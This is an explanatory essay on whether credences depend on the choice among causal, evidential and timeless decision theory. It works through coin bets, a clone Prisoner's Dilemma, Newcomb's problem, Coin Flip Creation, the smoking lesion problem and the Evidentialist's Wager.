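# Do Probabilities Depend on Decision Theory? Coin Flips and the Dispute between Causal, Evidential and Timeless Decision Theory

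## Credence, chance and three rules for choosing

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she does not know how things will turn out. Most theories combine how probable she thinks each outcome is with how much she wants it. Causal, evidential and timeless decision theory are three rival ways to combine them. Since a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick, philosophers have argued over cases in which followers of causal and evidential theory choose differently, and timeless theory has been part of the dispute since 2010. Most of the dispute is about what to do. A separate question is whether adopting one of these theories also changes a person's beliefs about how probable things are. Coin flips make a good test because everyone can agree in advance on the chance of heads, so any later disagreement must have come from something else.

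### Credence and chance

The word "probability" has two meanings. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A *chance* is the objective probability of an event, which does not depend on what anyone believes. A fair coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads even if the person tossing it is convinced it will land tails. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), attached the chance to the whole set-up of coin, tosser, air and landing surface, and distinguished it from frequency. Ten tosses of a fair coin may well produce seven heads, even though the chance of heads on each toss is 1/2.

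Chances also change with time. Just before a coin is tossed at noon, the chance of heads is 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the chance becomes 1 and stays 1. Someone who has not looked can still have a credence of 1/2 in heads at five past twelve. This difference between chance and credence matters for several of the coin puzzles, which concern what someone should believe about a coin that has already landed.

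Lewis used a questionnaire to work out how credence should follow chance. In the first case, a person is sure that the coin to be tossed at noon is fair, and she knows nothing else relevant. Her credence in heads should be 50%. In the second, she also knows that the coin has a displaced centre of mass and landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, but she remains sure that the chance this time is 50%. Lewis's answer is still 50%, because the record is relevant to the next toss only as evidence about the chance, and she is already sure of the chance. In the third, a fairly reliable witness tells her in the afternoon that the coin landed heads. Her credence should then be close to 100%, even though she is still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%. In the last case, she is unsure of the chance itself: she has credence 27% that it is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her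 credence in heads should be the weighted average, which is 62%.

Lewis called the general rule the *Principal Principle*. Let C be any reasonable credence function to start out with, A a proposition such as "the coin falls heads", X the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E any further evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at that time. Then

C(A | X & E) = x

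where the upright bar means "given". Admissible evidence is, roughly, evidence that bears on the outcome only by way of its chance, as the record of earlier tosses does. The witness's report is inadmissible. So is the crystal ball in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, which reliably depicts the future and shows the coin landing heads. Lewis later gave up the principle for a variant, but the change matters little for an ordinary coin.

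The principle doesn't mention acts, wants or bets. A person who knows that a coin is fair seems to have her credence in heads before she considers what to do. But Lewis declined to say what makes an initial credence function reasonable. He also set aside, as a complication, *self-locating* beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is and go beyond any belief about what the world is like. If decision theory has any bearing on credence, these are two likely places for it.

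### Expected value

A person with credences still needs a rule for acting on them. All three theories build on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the probability of heads is 0.5, an offer of £20 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × £20 + 0.5 × £0, or £10. Where money is a poor measure of what someone wants, theorists use *utility*, a number for how much she wants an outcome. In the coin cases, money can stand in for utility.

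The probability of an outcome can vary with the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would have had more fun without studying. She overlooks that studying makes her more likely to pass. In the textbook's example, she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing has utility 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not; failing has utility −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has −0.6. An expected utility calculation should therefore weight each outcome by its probability *if* one performs the act, and the three theories differ over how to interpret that "if".

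A coin example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows that "the probability of heads next if the coin shows heads now" has more than one reading. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads on its first toss, that is evidence that the second toss will land heads too, though the first has no influence on the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, and a person gives each a credence of 0.5. Her credence in heads on the second toss is at first 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, her credence that the coin favours heads rises to 0.8, and her credence in heads on the second toss rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If a friend instead lays the coin on the table heads up, she learns nothing about the bias, and her credence in heads on the next toss stays at 0.5. The probability is therefore 0.68 when "if" is about evidence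 and 0.5 when it is about influence.

### The three theories

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) takes the "if" as a matter of evidence. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, u(O) is the utility of an outcome, and P(O | A) is one's credence in the outcome given that one performs the act. By definition P(O | A) equals P(O & A) divided by P(A), so it exists only if one has some credence that one will perform A. The approach goes back to Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, which Brad Armendt sets out as the background to the causal alternative. A follower of EDT picks the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had performed.

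Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (first published in 1981), granted that Jeffrey's theory was simple and powerful but observed that causal relations go unmentioned in it. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) puts them back. Lewis did so with *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things one cares about do and do not depend causally on one's present acts. One's acts have no influence on which of these accounts is true, so the formula needs only the plain, unconditional credence in each hypothesis K:

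U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K & A)

In a case from the textbook, someone has tossed a coin and, depending on the result, has either put £1,000,000 in a box or left it empty. Another person may take the box or leave it. On one dependency hypothesis, she gets £1,000,000 if she takes the box and nothing if she leaves it; on the other, she gets nothing either way. Her credence in each hypothesis is 1/2, so taking the box is worth £500,000.

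Coins also help to explain why Lewis chose this form. In an earlier version, which Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis in 1972 and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978, the weights are the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen". That works for a coin that has already landed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that for a coin not yet flipped, it may be false or indeterminate that it would land heads, and likewise for tails, so the two probabilities need not add up to 1. Lewis's formula avoids this problem because a dependency hypothesis can include "if I flip the coin, it has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads", and u(K & A) is then an average over heads and tails.

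*Timeless decision theory* (TDT) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He sketched it in an online post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and argued for it at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He treats a decision as the result of a calculation, and a calculation can run in more than one place. Two pocket calculators working on the same sum will show the same answer, though neither affects the other. In the same way, if someone predicts a person's choice by working through her reasoning step by step, the prediction and the choice are results of one calculation. A follower of TDT chooses as if she were fixing that result wherever the calculation runs:

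T(A) = Σ P(O | my decision procedure returns A) · u(O)

Yudkowsky gives this core in words and puts off the full formal version, to which he wanted to add further steps. A deterministic procedure can return only one result in a given situation, so the condition after the bar is logically impossible whenever it supposes a different result. Yudkowsky accepts that the person deciding has to imagine impossible worlds, which she can do because she does not yet know which of them are impossible. He does not offer a general method for assigning probabilities in such worlds.

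In 2009, before the long paper appeared, Wei Dai proposed a successor to TDT, which became *updateless decision theory*, in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Its followers choose the policy that was best by their prior probabilities, without first updating on what they have observed. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced the name *functional decision theory* for approaches of this family. Even the people who use these names disagree somewhat about how they fit together. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which Rob Bensinger published, Abram Demski calls functional decision theory with ordinary updating "basically TDT", while Bensinger doubts that anyone meant the newer name to cover the older theory.

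In most everyday choices the three formulas lead to the same act. They can lead to different acts when something correlates with the choice without being an effect of it, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box according to the choice it expects.

### Three senses of dependence

Yudkowsky sets the formulas of EDT and CDT side by side and concludes that the dispute between them is "purely over probability assignments". But the weights in the two formulas are not rival credences in the same proposition, so it does not follow by definition that probabilities depend on decision theory. The person with the biased coin holds both the 0.68 and the 0.5 without contradiction. A follower of EDT and a follower of CDT could likewise share every credence, conditional and unconditional, and differ only over which of them to multiply by the utilities. This leaves open whether the credences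 themselves can vary with the theory, and someone who thinks they can might mean any of three things.

She might mean that the correct decision theory helps determine which credence a body of evidence supports. This is the *normative claim*. For example, a woman wakes up not knowing what day it is. Someone could hold that whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3 depends on which decision theory is right, because the wrong pairing of credence and theory would lead her to accept bets that lose money however the coin landed. If so, whether a credence function is "reasonable" in Lewis's sense would depend partly on decision theory. An opponent would reply that credences should depend only on evidence, and that a losing bet indicates a fault in how she bets.

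The *evidential claim* is that followers of different decision theories know different things about themselves and so come to believe different things, even though the rules of evidence are the same for all of them. In one of the textbook's examples, a demon who is very good at predicting choices has put money in a red box and a green box, in amounts that depend on which box the demon expects the chooser to take. A woman who notices that she is inclined to take the red box should become confident that the demon predicted red. Suppose her decision theory gives her that inclination, while a man with another theory is inclined to take green in his own game. The two will then expect different sums in boxes that look alike. Neither has made a mistake, and an onlooker who knew both of them well would agree with each about that person's boxes.

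The *measurement claim* concerns the credences that an observer attributes to someone based on her choices. Decision theorists' general technique for this is the representation theorem, which shows that if a person's preferences among acts meet certain constraints, some probability function and utility function give expected utilities that agree with those preferences. But the theorist has to supply the formula for expected utility. Jeffrey proved a theorem for the evidential formula and Armendt proved one for the causal formula. James Joyce's very general theorem of 1999 yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

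The credence we infer from a bet can depend on which decision theory we think the bettor follows. Suppose a woman will pay at most 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if a coin lands heads. An observer who thinks she follows CDT will conclude that her credence in heads is 0.4. An observer who thinks she follows EDT will conclude only that her credence in heads *given that she buys the ticket* is 0.4. If she regards buying the ticket as a sign of tails, her unconditional credence in heads may be 0.5. The observers can't tell from the price alone which of them is right.

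## An ordinary bet on a coin flip: why the three theories agree

A friend offers a woman a ticket for $40. He will flip a coin, and the ticket pays $100 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. She is sure that the coin is fair, has no other evidence about the flip and cares only about the money. If she buys the ticket, she gains $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails. If she declines, she neither gains nor loses.

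A follower of EDT weights these outcomes by her credence in heads *given that she buys the ticket*. Buying it tells her nothing about how the coin will land, so this credence is 1/2:

V(buy) = 0.5 × $60 + 0.5 × (−$40) = +$10

A follower of CDT uses her credences in dependency hypotheses. With a fair coin that nobody has flipped yet, she is certain of one such hypothesis: if she buys, she has a chance of 1/2 of gaining $60 and a chance of 1/2 of losing $40. The hypothesis gets a weight of 1, and she averages over heads and tails within it:

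U(buy) = 1 × [0.5 × $60 + 0.5 × (−$40)] = +$10

A follower of TDT asks how probable heads is on the supposition that her decision procedure returns "buy". Nothing about the flip depends on what the procedure returns, so the answer is again 1/2:

T(buy) = 0.5 × $60 + 0.5 × (−$40) = +$10

Declining is worth $0 under every formula, so followers of all three theories buy the ticket. At a price of p dollars, buying is worth 50 − p dollars under each formula, so they would all stop buying once the price reached $50. Someone who watches the woman haggle can therefore infer that her credence in heads is 1/2 without knowing which theory she follows.

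The causal calculation works only because the dependency hypothesis includes a chance. Under the older version of CDT, which uses conditionals, she might give zero credence to both "if I bought, I would gain $60" and "if I bought, I would lose $40", and the ticket's calculated value would then be $0. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives a more glaring example, a $1 bet on heads that costs $100. Its calculated value is also $0, the same as declining, so the theory would wrongly permit her to take it. The formula is at fault, since her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout.

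### Three independence conditions

The three calculations give the same result because the coin is independent of her choice in three ways.

*Evidential independence* means that supposing she performs an act doesn't change her credence in heads: P(H | A) = P(H) for every act A open to her. But an act can easily be evidence about its surroundings. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of someone who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If they pick up the $1, they probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000.

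*Causal independence* means that her act does not influence how the coin lands. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes Gibbard and Harper's definition, on which a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would obtain given one act exactly when it would given the other. For a coin that has not yet been flipped, the corresponding condition is that the chance of heads would be the same whichever act she chose.

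*Procedural independence* means that her credence in heads is the same whatever result she supposes her decision procedure returns. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal influence as a special case of dependence on a calculation, so a coin that her act could influence would also fail this condition. A coincidence does not count as dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

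Given all three conditions, the agreement extends to every bet on the coin. Let c be her credence in heads, and let A be any act that leaves her with w if the coin lands heads and l if it lands tails. By evidential independence,

V(A) = P(H | A) · w + P(not-H | A) · l = c · w + (1 − c) · l

For CDT, let x be the chance of heads according to a dependency hypothesis K. By causal independence x is the same for every act, so u(K & A) is x · w + (1 − x) · l. The Principal Principle makes her credence in heads equal to the average of these chances, weighted by her credence in each hypothesis. Averaging over the hypotheses therefore gives

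U(A) = c · w + (1 − c) · l

By procedural independence, P(H | my decision procedure returns A) is also c, so T(A) is the same sum. The three theories therefore assign each bet the same value, whatever the stakes, and rank any set of bets on the coin the same way.

The proof makes two small assumptions: she has nonzero credence that she will perform each act, as EDT's formula requires, and she has no inadmissible evidence about the flip. Gallow needs the second assumption even to show that the later versions of CDT by Howard Sobel and Joyce agree with Lewis's.

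Yudkowsky and Soares reach a more general result by treating each theory as a way of editing a model of the world. A follower of EDT conditions the whole model on the act. A follower of CDT uses Judea Pearl's *do* operation, which sets the act and recalculates only what lies downstream of it in a causal graph. A follower of functional decision theory, which for this purpose is close enough to TDT, sets the result of her decision procedure and recalculates whatever depends on that. In a model of the coin bet, the procedure determines the act, and the act and the coin determine the payoff. No arrow leads from the procedure or the act to the coin, so each kind of editing changes the payoff but leaves the coin's probability of heads at 1/2.

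Yudkowsky and Soares call the edited models hypotheticals. A person builds them from her beliefs to compare acts, so people who edit their models differently may still share every credence.

The three theories agree whenever the act is correlated with other things only because it affects them, leaving aside the procedure that produces the act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has a narrower version of this result, in which functional decision theory and CDT give the same advice if only the act depends on the decision function.

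This condition is weaker than full independence. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concerns a coin that nobody will flip unless the person chooses to gamble. If the friend with the $40 ticket follows this rule, heads depends on whether the woman buys, because without a purchase there is no flip. If she is 80% confident that she will buy, her credence that the coin will land heads is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. But all three formulas use the probability of heads *if she buys*, which is still 1/2, so the ticket is still worth $10. The theories can disagree only if one of the independence conditions fails, but they may still agree when one does.

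### Landed coins, biased coins and digits of pi

Suppose the friend flips the coin first, covers it without looking, and then offers the ticket. The chance of heads is now either 1 or 0. A follower of CDT considers two dependency hypotheses, one in which the coin shows heads and buying would gain her $60, and one in which it shows tails and buying would lose her $40. She gives each a credence of 1/2, so her expected gain from buying is still $10. The calculations for EDT and TDT don't change. If the friend has peeked and seems eager to sell, the buyer should lower her credence in heads, whichever theory she follows.

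Some people think a coin in the air is not very different from a covered one. Yudkowsky's post *Probability is in the Mind* argues that it may be "just plain wrong" to say that even a fair coin has an inherent 50% probability of heads, because the grip, the force of the flip and the air currents may all but guarantee one result. Someone who doesn't know which result these factors favour should still have a credence of 1/2. On this view, handing over $40 might even jog the friend's arm and change how the coin lands, so the flip would not be causally independent of the purchase. But if the woman has no idea which way the result would change, her credence that the coin would land heads if she bought is still 1/2, and the ticket keeps its value.

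A coin of unknown bias changes the number, but it changes it equally for everyone. Take the person in Lewis's questionnaire who is unsure whether the chance of heads is 50%, 35% or 80%. The $40 ticket is worth $10 on the first hypothesis, −$5 on the second and $40 on the third. A follower of CDT weights these values by her credences in the three hypotheses:

0.27 × $10 + 0.22 × (−$5) + 0.51 × $40 = $22

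A follower of EDT or TDT can start from her overall credence in heads, 0.62, and calculate 0.62 × $60 − 0.38 × $40, which is also $22. Watching the coin land a few times would change the credences used in both sums, but buying a ticket would not, because it doesn't involve observing the coin.

The bet can also be on a *logical coin*, an unknown mathematical fact that stands in for a flip. Suppose the ticket pays $100 if the millionth binary digit of pi is 1. The woman has not calculated the digit and has no reason to favour 1 over 0, so her credence is 1/2 and the ticket is worth $10. The online post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* mentions a similar bet, which wins $10,000 if the millionth digit of pi is odd and loses $100 if it is even. With a credence of 1/2 in each, that bet is worth $4,950 under all three formulas.

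A credence of 1/2 is harder to explain for a digit of pi than for a coin flip, because the digit could not have been different. Lewis defined credence as a distribution over possible worlds. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so its probability on his definition is 1. Anyone who is unsure of the digit therefore needs a different account of credence, whether she follows EDT, CDT or TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. If the woman works out the digit, her credence should go to 1 or 0 on all three theories.

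Logical coins pose a special difficulty for TDT, because the result of a deterministic decision procedure is also a mathematical fact, and a follower of TDT has to suppose it different from what it is. That supposition leads to a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including either value of the digit. She needs a way to suppose a different result without changing pi. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she already has a graph of which mathematical facts depend on which, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to construct one in general, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. For a bet on pi the right graph is obvious, since no one thinks that pi depends on whether a woman buys a ticket. But procedural independence here rests on a judgement about the particular case, not on a general method.

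### Does stipulating independence settle the matter in advance?

An opponent could object that the three theories agree here only because the proof removes every connection between the choice and the coin, when the theories differ over how to treat connections between a choice and the rest of the world. The framework Leonard Savage published in 1954 had such a separation built in. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes it as a framework in which states lie outside the decision maker's control and acts receive no probabilities. EDT and CDT both depart from that framework, but what they added makes no difference in an ordinary coin bet.

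The objection is right about the proof, but for an ordinary coin we don't have to assume evidential independence. It follows from the Principal Principle if we grant that facts about the woman's choice are admissible. Let E be the proposition "I follow EDT and I will buy the ticket". E can bear on the flip only through the chance of heads, which she already knows, so her credence in heads given E should be 1/2. The same holds if we replace EDT with CDT or TDT, or buying with declining. Lewis described credence based on known chances as *resilient*, because further admissible evidence does not shift it. If the woman reads a book that converts her from CDT to EDT, she may learn something about herself, but nothing about the coin. Her choice of decision theory could be evidence about the flip only through some further link, as when someone has arranged for the coin to correlate with her bet.

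Such a link need not involve any influence on the coin. Some philosophers use the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom of causal modelling, to guarantee that an act treated as an outside intervention is probabilistically independent of whatever it does not affect. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that this guarantee fails when a person has "exotic evidence", meaning evidence about something she regards as causally downstream. Suppose a perfectly reliable fortune-teller has told the woman that she will lose no money today. Buying the ticket would then be conclusive evidence of heads, even though it would not affect the coin. A follower of any of the three theories could have this evidence from the fortune-teller.

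Someone who accepts the normative claim, that the correct decision theory helps determine the correct credence, can agree with all of this. She thinks a credence has to suit the correct decision theory, and 1/2 suits all three theories here because they value every bet on the coin alike. Her opponent thinks the evidence fixes the credence at 1/2 before anyone considers a bet. Both views give a credence of 1/2, so an ordinary coin flip can't show which is right.

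## The same probabilities, different choices

In an ordinary bet on a coin flip, the payoff depends only on what you choose and how the coin lands. If the payoff also depends on what someone else does, followers of the three theories can agree on the coin's probabilities and still choose differently. Schwarz (2008) describes such a game in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*.

### A coin game with a clone

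A fair coin has landed, but the player hasn't seen it. Two boxes each contain $60 if it landed heads, and both are empty if it landed tails. One box belongs to the player and the other to someone else. If the player opens her box, she keeps any money she finds, but she pays $40 if the box is empty. She pays another $40 if the other person opens an empty box. She doesn't care how the other person fares. With heads and tails each weighted by 1/2, her expected winnings are:

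| | Other person opens | Other person doesn't open |
|---|---|---|
| Player opens | −$10 | +$10 |
| Player doesn't open | −$20 | $0 |

For example, if both open, she gains $60 on heads and loses $80 on tails, for an average of −$10.

Opening is worth $10 more to her whatever the other person does, but she is worse off if both open than if neither does. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which each player's better choice leaves both worse off.

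Schwarz then makes the other person the player's clone, so that she can be confident they will choose alike. A follower of EDT expects −$10 if she opens, because her clone will almost certainly open too, and $0 if she doesn't. She leaves the box closed. A follower of CDT reasons that her choice has no influence on the clone's. Let q be her credence that the clone will open:

U(open) = q × (−$10) + (1 − q) × $10 = $10 − $20q

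U(don't open) = q × (−$20) + (1 − q) × $0 = −$20q

Opening the box is $10 better for every value of q, so she opens it. If she foresees her own choice, she may raise q, but opening is still $10 better. A follower of TDT treats her choice and the clone's as results of the same calculation. Like the follower of EDT, she compares −$10 for opening the box with $0 for leaving it closed, and she leaves it closed. Yudkowsky lists mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma among the results of TDT.

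All three players have a credence of 1/2 in heads, and it stays at 1/2 whether they suppose that they open the box or that they don't. They also agree that the clone will probably open if they do. The follower of CDT accepts this correlation but leaves it out of her calculation because her choice doesn't cause the clone's. The coin meets all three independence conditions, while the clone's choice meets only the causal one.

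Schwarz adds a side bet, which the player can buy before she decides about her box. It costs $65 and pays $140 if the coin landed tails. (Schwarz writes that it pays if there is money in the box, but in his payoff table it pays on tails, and the sure loss he derives requires this.) The bet's expected value is 0.5 × $140 − $65, or $5, so followers of all three theories buy it. The follower of CDT then opens her box, and so does her clone. On heads she wins $60 from the box and loses $65 on the bet, and on tails she loses $80 and gains $75, so she loses $5 either way. A follower of EDT or TDT keeps her box closed, so she loses $65 on heads and gains $75 on tails, for an average gain of $5.

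Schwarz nonetheless thinks the follower of CDT chooses correctly. Given that her clone opens, she would have lost $15 on average by keeping her own box closed. If her partner had been a follower of EDT, she would have gained $15 on average. In his view, followers of EDT do better only because they have better partners. Someone who favours EDT or TDT can answer that the clone will settle on whatever reasoning the player does, so she doesn't get her partner by luck.

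Neither side attributes the loss to the credence in heads. The agent who follows EDT has the same credence and avoids the loss, so a sure loss does not by itself show that a credence is wrong. This is relevant to the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Schwarz finds the same matrix.

### Newcomb's problem from one set of credences

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor takes the place of the clone. *Functional Decision Theory* gives a version in which a clear box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor is right 99% of the time. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing, and she has already left.

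Suppose that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and that the chooser's act credence is 1/2 for each option. Her credences in the four combinations are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| She two-boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

A follower of EDT reads the table by rows. Given that she one-boxes, her credence that the box is full is 0.495 divided by 0.5, or 0.99. Given that she two-boxes, it is 0.01. So

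V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A follower of CDT adds up the columns. Whether the box is full does not depend causally on what she does now, so she has two dependency hypotheses, "full" and "empty", each with a credence of 0.5:

U(one-box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

U(two-box) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

If her credence that she will one-box were 0.9, her credence that the box is full would be 0.892. Under CDT, one-boxing would then be worth $892,000 and two-boxing $893,000, still a difference of $1,000. EDT's values would not change.

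A follower of TDT supposes that her decision procedure returns "one-box". *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* treats both her act and the predictor's earlier act as descendants of that computation, so she recalculates both. The predictor is wrong 1% of the time, so the box is 99% likely to be full when she supposes "one-box" and 1% likely when she supposes "two-box". Her expected values are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as for EDT, though she reaches them differently.

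*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) models the same problem in three stages. A Bayesian network represents the joint distribution. A causal Bayesian network also requires each arrow to represent a direct causal influence. A *mechanised* network adds variables for the mechanisms behind the ordinary variables, and the mechanism behind a decision is the chooser's decision rule. Here, a follower of TDT can suppose that the rule changes and let both the act and the prediction change with it.

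The usual argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave richer. Joyce replies that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this reply in *Functional Decision Theory* and answer that the predictor pays people according to which boxes they take, whatever their reasoning. Neither side accuses the other of misjudging the odds, and a two-boxer can agree that 99% of one-boxers find the million.

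### Coin Flip Creation

In 2017 Johannes Treutlein devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which a coin flip replaces the prediction. Omega, a flawless and trustworthy predictor, tells the chooser that it flipped a fair coin on the day it created her. On heads, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made her someone who would one-box in this problem. On tails, it left the box empty and made her someone who would two-box.

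Her credence in heads is 1/2 before she knows what she will do, and 1 given that she one-boxes. This doesn't conflict with the Principal Principle, because the coin influenced her choice, which makes the choice inadmissible evidence, like a witness's report of how the coin landed. A follower of EDT compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes, while a follower of CDT compares $500,000 with $501,000 and two-boxes. Treutlein expects a follower of TDT to two-box as well, because the coin didn't run her decision procedure or anything like it. He concludes that only EDT gives the right advice.

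Critics reply that this isn't a proper decision problem. Someone whom the coin made a one-boxer will one-box, so advising her to do otherwise is pointless. Treutlein anticipated this objection and answered that physics settles everyone's choices, so Omega's creations are in the same position as everyone else. But an ordinary deterministic person's choice can still depend on whether she hears a good argument, while the choice Omega's creations make here can't depend on any argument about it.

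In another reply, three teachers each raise two children on a different decision theory, one child from a heads flip and one from a tails flip. Each teacher ends up with one pupil who gets the million and one who gets only $1,000. The tails child who learned EDT wants to one-box but somehow takes both boxes. Treutlein answers that if teaching could change the children's reasoning, the correlation with the coin would disappear, and if it couldn't, Omega might have made the tails child someone whom EDT would never persuade.

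The answer makes it harder to hold that the choosers share a credence in heads. If Omega fixed people's choices by giving them decision theories, a woman who knows that she follows EDT already has strong evidence of heads, and a man who knows that he follows CDT has strong evidence of tails. The evidential claim would be true in this case. The two share a credence of 1/2 only if they have not yet taken their own theories into account.

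Treutlein also described a second version, in which Omega creates the chooser in the same way but then simulates her decision and fills the box according to the simulation. He thinks a follower of an updateless theory would probably one-box in this version, because a copy of her reasoning now determines the contents of the box. He found it odd that the right choice should change when the correlations, probabilities and payoffs all stay the same. A defender of updateless theories will say this is no odder than a follower of CDT caring whether a correlation is causal.

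### Uncertainty between decision theories

A person can use a single set of credences to work out the best choice under each of two decision theories, and she has reason to do so if she isn't sure which theory is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues formulate EDT and the older, conditional version of CDT with the same credence function and value function. They argue that the value function must be the same because a decision theory is a rule for acting on the values and beliefs a person already has.

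In one of their cases, the clear box contains $980,000, the opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is again 99% accurate. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,980,000 + 0.99 × $980,000, which is also $990,000. A follower of EDT is therefore indifferent, while a follower of CDT would pay up to $980,000 for the right to take both boxes. Someone who is 90% confident in EDT and 10% confident in CDT should two-box, because she loses nothing according to EDT and gains $980,000 according to CDT.

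When both theories have something at stake, she needs a way to weigh them. MacAskill proposed in 2016 that she weight each theory's value for an act by her credence in the theory. Suppose she faces the standard Newcomb problem with a credence of only 10% in EDT. One-boxing is $979,000 better according to EDT and $1,000 worse according to CDT, so on balance it is ahead by

0.1 × $979,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $97,000

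If an argument for CDT then lowers her credence in EDT to 5%, she weighs one-boxing against two-boxing differently, but her credence that the box is full stays the same, and so does her credence that it is full given that she one-boxes.

The wager in the paper's title extends this reasoning to altruists. In a very large universe, many people much like the chooser probably face similar choices. If she is altruistic, the stakes are multiplied under EDT, because her choice is evidence about how well all these people do. The stakes under CDT stay the same, because her choice has no effect on the others. MacAskill and his co-authors conclude that an altruist who is unsure should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be correct. They admit that this kind of hedging may lead to a regress, because she could also be unsure which rule to use for weighing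 the theories, and then how to weigh those rules.

A sceptic could object that we know a person's credences and values only through her preferences, and that followers of EDT and CDT have different preferences. MacAskill and colleagues answer with Joyce's representation theorem, which covers preferences and beliefs held under a supposition. If the supposition is trivially true, such as "I will either one-box or not", supposing it as evidence is equivalent to supposing it causally. The two theories therefore place the same constraints on her under that supposition, and her values can be fixed there.

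### What TDT needs besides the credences

A follower of EDT needs only the table of credences to choose in Newcomb's problem, but a follower of CDT also needs to know that her act doesn't influence what is in the box. A follower of TDT needs to know something different, as another case with the same table shows.

In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% get lung cancer. Smoking is harmless. *Functional Decision Theory* sets the value of the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and of avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. To match the numbers in Newcomb's problem, we can assume that half of people have the lesion and that they are the only people who smoke, and that all of them do. The table of credences is then the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "refrains" in place of "one-boxes" and "no cancer" in place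 of "full". A follower of EDT refrains, because the expected value is $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. A follower of CDT smokes, because CDT puts the expected value at $501,000 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining.

A follower of TDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion does not contain a model of her reasoning. She uses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 in Newcomb's problem and 0.5 throughout in the lesion problem, although her credences about acts and outcomes are the same in both. To argue that the cases really differ, Yudkowsky imagined offers of binding commitments. A follower of CDT would gladly commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but she would refuse a commitment not to smoke. A causal theorist can accept this and explain it causally, because an early commitment influences the prediction and a later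 choice does not.

TDT requires a person to have credences about what various calculations return, including her own decision procedure. It also requires her to suppose that her procedure returns something it doesn't, the difficulty that logical coins raised for TDT. Her credences alone don't determine what would follow from that supposition, because once she had worked out the real result, she would have a credence of 0 in any other. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for an intelligent system that is part of its own environment needs *counterpossibles*, suppositions of logical impossibilities. They discuss two formal methods, one based on graphical models and the other on searching for proofs.

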